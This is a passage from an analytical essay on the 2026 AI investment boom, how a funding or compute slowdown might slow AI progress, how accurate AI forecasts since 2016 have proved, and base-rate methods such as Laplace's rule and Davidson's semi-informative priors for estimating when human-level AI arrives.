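The present boom is much larger and has different sponsors. Some of the best figures come from the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of the main builders of data centres, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, at more than $210 billion in the same three months, 84% more than a year before.

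The table compares the two booms, without adjusting for inflation.

| | Expert systems, 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, and companies investing about $1 billion a year by 1985 | Investors, large technology companies and customers |
| Revenue | Billions of dollars in 1988 for the whole industry | $17 billion in three months for Anthropic alone |
| Users | AI groups inside large corporations | 78% of organisations, by a recent estimate |
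| Dependence on a few firms | Hundreds of companies, but a few large government programmes | Four companies plan to invest $720–740 billion this year |
| Cost of the next step | About 2,000 person-years of rule-writing for Cyc | $1–10 billion for the next generation of training runs |

Wide use doesn't guarantee profit. Senator, who gives the 78% figure, also cites a finding that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI (AI that produces text or images) were failing. But according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

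Future spending commitments are the greater weakness. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, so the company has to keep growing quickly. Its revenue grew 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the one before, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

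Investors have become nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value on 29 October, Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. A week later, shares tied to AI data centres plunged in what AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) called a "wipeout". An index of chip companies fell 10.7% on 20 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Rally Hits A Wall*. On 25 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index was briefly 20% below its recent high, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business, closed on 4 December at its lowest price since May 2023.

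Some of the causes were unrelated to AI's capabilities. Rising interest rates made data centres more expensive to finance, and Donald Trump announced new tariffs. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose 31.5% in one day after its board reinstated its chief executive, then fell again the next day.

Share prices have fallen, but investment hasn't yet. At the end of October, the large technology companies still planned to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought their combined spending was likely to reach a trillion dollars. But they made those plans before the worst of the falls, and three of the four were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in. In NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, one economist describes the AI bubble as deflating rather than bursting, while an analyst says construction may slow because financing costs more and AI revenue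 is lagging.

### From less money to slower progress

A large enough cut in investment would probably slow AI progress, because companies would buy less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of today's largest training runs at about $500 million each. It warns that if investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and training compute would then grow much more slowly than its recent rate of fivefold a year.

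Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would matter. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its methods use that compute. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also require compute. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute:

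future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too. Because the growth is exponential, halving its rate turns fourfold annual growth into twofold. Horizons that had doubled every four months would double every eight.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then be able to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

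Time horizons have grown faster since then, so those dates are probably too late. At METR's recent pace, time horizons would reach a working year in autumn 2028. If compute growth halved now, the formula would delay that to summer 2030.

To test their assumptions, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute much as the theory predicted, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive.

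The formula also assumes that research is limited by compute for experiments, not by the number of researchers. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. If AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI, as METR's researchers believe, a fall in investment might slow progress less than the formula implies. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage would limit them too.

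Existing computers would remain useful after a crash. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty years. If the four large companies cut capital spending to what it was a year earlier, they would still be investing about $114 billion a quarter, so total computing power would keep growing, but more slowly.

### How long can compute keep growing?

Most estimates put the end of the current growth between 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or power.

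Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is less optimistic, because larger projects take longer. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, should take four to five years to build. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. So investors will have to pay for the next generation before they know how much the previous one earned.

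The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts fairly fast growth until 2029–2031. By then a single training system would use five gigawatts, and its computing would cost at least $50 billion a year.

OpenAI's budget shows how soon money could become the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI kept tripling its spending every year, it would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029. That is more than Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to invest in total in 2027.

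The supply of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies' computing capacity is growing about fourfold a year, but its *AI scaling* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can grow faster than the supply only by taking a larger share of it. A company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would own all of it in about five years if the company's capacity grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold.

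### Losses, slowdowns and wrong forecasts

People often treat investors' losses, slower progress and failed forecasts as one event, but any of them can happen without the others.

Investors can lose money because AI is improving. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between its second and third quarters, which may reflect competition from cheaper models. Alphabet's fall was partly due to fear that AI would replace Google's search business. Progress also continued during the slump after the expert-systems bust, with Deep Blue's chess victory and the proof of the Robbins conjecture.

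Progress can also slow while investors do well. If power or chips ran short, companies that already owned data centres could charge more for using them. There are already signs of this, as Microsoft says demand exceeds its supply and Anthropic pays significantly more for computing power under short-term contracts than under long ones. A forecaster who had predicted such a slowdown would be right.

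Forecasts can fail even when investment and progress are both strong. The AI researchers who in 2024 expected a major mathematical breakthrough around 2054 were wrong because progress was so fast. A forecast of human-level AI by 2028 could prove too early even if time horizons kept growing at today's rate, because AI might complete year-long software projects and still be unable to do much other human work.

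A good forecast should already include the risk of a funding collapse. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance of a collapse before 2030, and gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by then if funding holds up and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. If funding did collapse, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 20%, but the collapse wouldn't show that the original 50% was wrong.

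## How accurate have AI forecasts been since 2016?

Judging whether a forecaster was right to say 50% takes more than one outcome, but dozens are enough. Since 2016, several groups have collected enough dated forecasts about AI to start scoring them. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests of their capabilities, while they have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects on the wider world.

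### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running of these projects is a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence". An earlier survey used that phrase for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people.

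In 2016 the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. In the December 2024 survey it was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian article about the results.

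The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If nothing had surprised the researchers, the date would have stayed at 2061 and the wait would have shrunk only to 37 years. This suggests that the researchers of 2016 underestimated the pace of progress, but the only evidence is that later researchers disagreed with them, since no such machine exists yet. However, when another team contacted some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*.

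The sudden change in 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the answers to narrower questions. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks. The predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the predicted date for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may have been responding partly to the general mood.

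Small changes in wording make an even bigger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date was 2116 instead of 2047. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap, though they suggest people asked about occupations may have become more cautious because they first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the latest survey the gap was still 56 years.

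The form of the question also affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a wait of 34 years. The published date combines both groups. To produce it, analysts also fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps depend on the analysts' judgement.

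It isn't clear which way the choice of respondents biases the result. About 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

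Some of the narrower forecasts have already proved wrong, most clearly in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that a top journal would publish. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. A year later, the forecast for solving such a problem had moved to about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

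### Errors that cancelled out

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because their questions are about quantities that somebody will measure on a known date. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts on those 69 for bias.

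Each Metaculus forecast assigned probabilities across a range of possible values. If forecasts are unbiased, about half of the results should fall above the forecast's median and half below, with no bunching at either end of the range. Prieto found this pattern when he pooled all the questions.

The overall result hid errors in opposite directions. The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, but overestimated how much power supercomputers would gain and how many papers researchers would post. Their economic forecasts, such as those for the value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

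The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Prieto notes that these supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in any six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts also weren't very good overall. About 70% did better than spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed values, and their average score was well below the site's usual standard.

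When forecasts in the tournament were too high, they tended to be much too high. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, four times as many results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. In the tournament, more results fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. The forecasters therefore underestimated how far results could fall short of their expectations, even though they were too pessimistic about benchmarks.

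### The olympiad gold medal

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war, as well as "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions settled so far.

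Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

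The olympiad result came about five years earlier than even the experts had expected. The experts and the superforecasters were both surprised on all four questions, the superforecasters more so.

The same participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so their AI forecasts didn't simply reflect pessimism about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 32 times as much as they actually did. These technologies require factories and equipment, while a language model can improve as soon as somebody finishes training a better one. That difference may partly explain why the forecasts erred in opposite directions, though two climate questions aren't enough to establish it.

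Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these assumptions suited many of the questions, which concerned slow changes or unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one person, but still didn't beat assuming that the trend would continue.

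### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. The AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, invited its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

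| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
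| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly by luck. While people were submitting their forecasts, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The combined forecast of 40% fell between them.

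Some respondents underestimated the hacking scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones, which might bring unwelcome attention from regulators and the press. They misjudged corporate behaviour as well as the technology.

The respondents' largest miss was on revenue, which they underestimated even though they thought AI might soon transform the world. Their forecasts were low partly because the starting figure was several months old. But even a forecaster who started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, which was still too low. The respondents also expected far more public worry about technology than there was.

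### How wide should a range be?

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) showed that many of these ranges must be too narrow, even though the outcomes were not yet known.

Carlini asked readers what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition. The ranges they gave overlapped so little that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, when about 90% should contain the right answer. He found overconfidence on his other questions too, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's jobs and among people who thought it was a fad.

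The AI Digest's respondents did much better. Some gave 80% confidence ranges, and between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, depending on the benchmark. Pooled across the five benchmarks in Epoch AI's figures, the share was 81%, close to the 80% expected. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

Ranges were optional in that survey, so the people who gave them may have been unusually careful. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, on tests with published scores. Carlini's readers had to forecast two to five years ahead, and most of them had no past data for some of the questions. People probably allow too little for surprises when they forecast without familiar measurements, as anyone forecasting human-level AI must.

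### Todd's eighteen months

Forecasters generally became too pessimistic about AI progress in 2025 and 2026. Todd compared the main groups in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the exception, and Todd thought their predicted dates were only modestly too early.

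Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts questions every month and compares their answers with those of other groups. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030.

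The AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd and the panel gave much lower figures for the end of 2026. The panel's members were more distinguished, but the AI Digest's respondents, who already followed AI closely and expected it to move fast, were more accurate on this question.

Todd similarly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's scale by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours was closer.

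Almost nobody expected the advances in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040, which is only about 6% a year if the chance was the same every year. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

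Todd says that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued, and many of his early forecasts were too low. Three of his formal forecasts still fell within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed were much too low. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

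He scored his own forecasts, and he has some interest in showing that sceptics were wrong, because in early 2025 he published an article arguing that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But the benchmark results are public, and his conclusion is not very flattering to him. He also admits that one of his forecasts may be too high. He expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies passed $100 billion in July.

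### Late, missing and untested

Some prominent forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and counted only one as correct, the olympiad gold medal. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
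- Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025

One out of five is a poor score, but the site looks for bold claims, which fail more often than modest ones. The four misses also vary widely in size. Hinton's forecast is five years overdue. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic manager said AI was writing practically all of the company's code. Amodei's forecast therefore seems to have been late by months at most at his own company, though that doesn't make him right about code in general.

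Altman's forecast went wrong over adoption. AI agents improved quickly at programming and research during 2025, but shoppers and office workers were slower to adopt them. Observer reports that web browsers run by agents struggled to attract users, and that a trial in which people bought Walmart goods through ChatGPT had disappointing results. A forecaster could have correctly predicted what agents could do and might still have overestimated how soon people would want them.

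Most forecasters, including Todd, expected that AI wouldn't noticeably change economic growth or employment by now, and its effect on the whole economy has been small so far. Todd counts this forecast as a success. The panel's forecasts of everyday use were slightly too low. Most members thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

Forecasts about physical work have hardly been tested. In 2023 the researchers in Grace's survey thought AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new house in about 17. Neither forecast can be proved wrong for years. Today's forecasters could be too optimistic about robots in particular, and the questions scored so far would not show it yet.

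### Dates that moved both ways

AI progress was also slower at first than the best-known recent scenario predicted. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might surpass people at nearly everything. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but each thought it would more likely than not take somewhat longer.

By early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. The Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the group now expected AI to program without human help in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. Other forecasters underestimated progress in the same period, so a scenario could overestimate it and still be among the more accurate predictions available.

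The group then began moving its dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that programming agents had improved faster than the group expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", which a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

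In November, just after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they made a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defined such a researcher as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers without any AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

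Revising in both directions is a good sign, because if a forecaster's dates always move earlier, the previous dates were probably biased and the forecaster should have noticed. But the size of the November revision suggests overconfidence. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's figures imply that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

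These revisions are not results in the way that benchmark scores are. The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of an estimate about one company's internal work, and that estimate has a wide margin of error. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that the change is in the right direction but that some people may be overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months about their own pace.

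### From test scores to human-level AI

Taken at face value, the errors since 2022 lean clearly towards underestimating AI, but this is partly because underestimates show up sooner. If something forecast for 2054 happens early, the error is visible as soon as it happens, but if it's late, the error isn't visible until 2054 has passed. Suppose that in 2024 researchers expected ten achievements in 2034, and that five arrive eight years early and five arrive eight years late. By the end of 2026, the five early ones will have happened, but nobody will know that the other five are late until after 2034.

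The forecasts about mathematics were wrong by a wide margin, but the errors came to light early because progress was faster than forecast. Questions about a score on a fixed date are a fairer test, since they can be resolved however slow progress is. On the AI Digest's five benchmarks, four results were above the median forecast, two of them only very slightly.

There are also fewer independent misses than there appear to be, because the faster trend that began in 2024 raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would be wrong about all three. If the trend had faded in 2025, the same forecasters would probably have overestimated progress in all three areas.

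The choice of questions also affects the results. Benchmarks favour the checkable tasks that AI companies train their models on, and the companies advertise the scores. Some of the AI Digest's respondents predicted fast progress on software tests for this reason. There is no equally convenient score for running a school or looking after a patient, so forecasters are rarely asked about such work.

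Accurate short-range forecasters disagree about the long range. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no relationship between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still make long-range forecasts that differ by decades, because one thinks the tests measure much less of what human work requires.

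The scored forecasts refute the claim that people who predict AI progress always expect too much. They are weaker evidence about when machines will match people in every ability, because that date depends on whichever ability comes last. If human-level AI needs ten abilities, nine could arrive ten years earlier than forecast without human-level AI arriving any sooner.

One question from the 2022 tournament will test forecasts of general ability more directly. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%.

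## How far should old failures shift a forecast made today?

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 says that human-level AI is five years away. Someone who treats that forecast like an estimate from a builder who usually runs late would multiply the five years by the usual overrun.

Simon and Newell's chess forecast took four times as long as stated to come true. At that rate, a five-year forecast made today would take 20 years, and AI would arrive in about 2046. The experts in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the olympiad gold-medal standard in about eight years, but it took three, or roughly 0.4 times as long. At that rate, the five-year forecast would take two years, and AI would arrive at the end of 2028. Both calculations are only illustrations because each uses a single case, but the choice of reference class moves the answer by 18 years.

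Averaging the two past cases doesn't help much, because the result matches neither of them. Their multipliers of 4 and 0.4 turn a five-year forecast into 20 years and 2 years, which average 11. Averaging the multipliers as ratios (the square root of 4 × 0.4) gives about 1.3, which turns five years into a little over six.

Each of those forecasts was about a single skill. For forecasts of human-level AI, we know only the minimum multiplier, because it hasn't arrived. In 1960 Simon forecast 20 years, and 66 have passed, so his multiplier is at least 3.3. The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years, and 54 have passed, so its multiplier is at least about 1.1. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, the final figures would be 3.5 and about 1.2. Anyone who takes a multiplier from the famous short forecasts will therefore apply a much larger correction than someone who takes it from the poll, even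 though both were predicting the same kind of machine.

A five-year forecast made today has a similar target to Simon's, but its method may be closer to that of the recent benchmark forecasts, because many forecasters now extend measured trends. Simon had no such trend for general intelligence.

### If experts always say "soon"

A sceptic may ignore the date a forecaster gives and ask whether the forecast is evidence of anything. The standard way to answer this is Bayesian updating, which adjusts a starting probability, called the prior, according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

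Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI is near, and then hears experts say it is coming soon. Imagine 1,000 situations like this one, with AI near in 200 of them. If experts say "soon" 90% of the time whether or not AI is near, they say it in 180 of those 200 situations and in 720 of the other 800. AI is near in 180 of the 900 situations where they say it, or 20%, the same as the reader's starting estimate.

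If experts say "soon" in only 60% of the situations where AI is not near, they say it in 480 of the 800. The probability then rises to 180 out of 660, or 27%.

If experts have always predicted that AI would arrive soon, readers have a reason to ignore those predictions and return to their prior estimate, but not to conclude that AI is far off. Expert optimism would be evidence against AI being near only if experts were more optimistic when AI was far away than when it was close.

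Experts have not always said that human-level AI is near. Muehlhauser found that few of them seemed to discuss it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because the field had learned from its earlier mistakes. If experts say "soon" in about 90% of the situations where AI is near but only 30% of those where it is not, hearing them say it raises the probability that AI is near from 20% to 43%.

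These percentages are invented, and there are too few separate historical periods to estimate the real ones. They may also differ between speakers. An executive raising money for an AI company has a reason to say "soon" in any year, so a reader might put the chance of the executive saying it at 90% whether or not it is true. For a researcher with nothing to sell, the reader might use 90% if it is true and 30% if it is false.

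### Fifteen failures, or one?

The simplest source for the prior is a count of past failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such a record into a probability. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of successes.

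Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions that had failed by 2012. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes one success in 17, which gives the next forecast a 6% chance of being right. If we instead count three failed waves of optimism, the same method gives one in five, or 20%.

The smaller count is closer to the truth because the 15 failures are not independent. If ten people predict rain for the same afternoon, one dry afternoon makes all ten wrong. Similarly, the absence of human-level AI in 1980 alone refuted every forecast that had named 1980 or an earlier year.

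The forecasters also shared assumptions, such as that chess was a good test of general intelligence. If that assumption made several of them optimistic, their forecasts failed because of the same mistake.

Even three waves may be too many. The expert-systems boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow products, and Armstrong and Sotala note that most of the 15 failed predictions dated from before the winter that followed it. Without the 1980s, the count is two and Laplace's rule gives 25%. Counting only the founders' wave gives 33%. The rule gives 50% even with no failures, so much of the answer comes from the one imaginary success and one imaginary failure it adds to the data.

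### Seventy years without success

Counting years avoids the problem of deciding which forecasts were separate. In the 70 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, no one has built human-level AI. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another failure next year is 71/72. The year after that it is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. Multiplying these fractions gives a 71/81 chance of failure in all ten years. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

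Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that someone using this rule in 1956 would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The early predictions also depend on the unit of time. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if the rule is applied to months and falls to 83% if it is applied to two-year periods.

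Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have since failed, the chance for the next year becomes 1 in (*N* + *n*). Over the next *m* years it is

*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central choice was 1 in 300. After 70 failures, that gives a chance of success in the next ten years of 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. The table applies the formula to several starting points.

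| Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within ten years, as seen in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure drastically lower the probability that an extreme optimist should now give to AI arriving soon, but hardly change it for someone who always thought the problem would take centuries, because that person expected no success by now. Davidson concludes that past failure is a good reason to doubt very confident short forecasts, but can't by itself justify a very low probability. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years must have thought from the start that it was extraordinarily hard.

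### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how much time, labour and computing power AI research had used, and whether it had succeeded.

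He drew on four reference classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he estimated a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view.
- Other transformative technologies under development in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance, the world should expect several revolutions per decade, so he put the limit at 1 in 100 or lower.
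- Past technologies that transformed work and society. These are so rare that he set a limit of about 1 in 130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had settled at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He thought this class had the best data and the least relevance.

Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, stresses that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. Davidson's approach therefore still requires a judgement about which cases are comparable, but a reader can combine several classes instead of relying on one.

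### Counting effort instead of time

A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring progress, since far more AI research takes place in a year now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with other units, including a 1% increase in the total research done so far and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run.

A simpler version of the calculation counts doublings of compute instead of years. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about 67 times since Rosenblatt's 1958 demonstration, or roughly once a year. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, it would double another 18 times in the next ten years. If each doubling is given the chance previously given to a year, starting at 1 in 300, the probability for those ten years is 18 ÷ 384, or 4.7%, compared with 2.6% when counting years. If the growth rate halved after 2030, there would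 be about 13 doublings and the probability would be 3.4%.

Davidson's own figures, for the period from 2021 to 2036, differ more.

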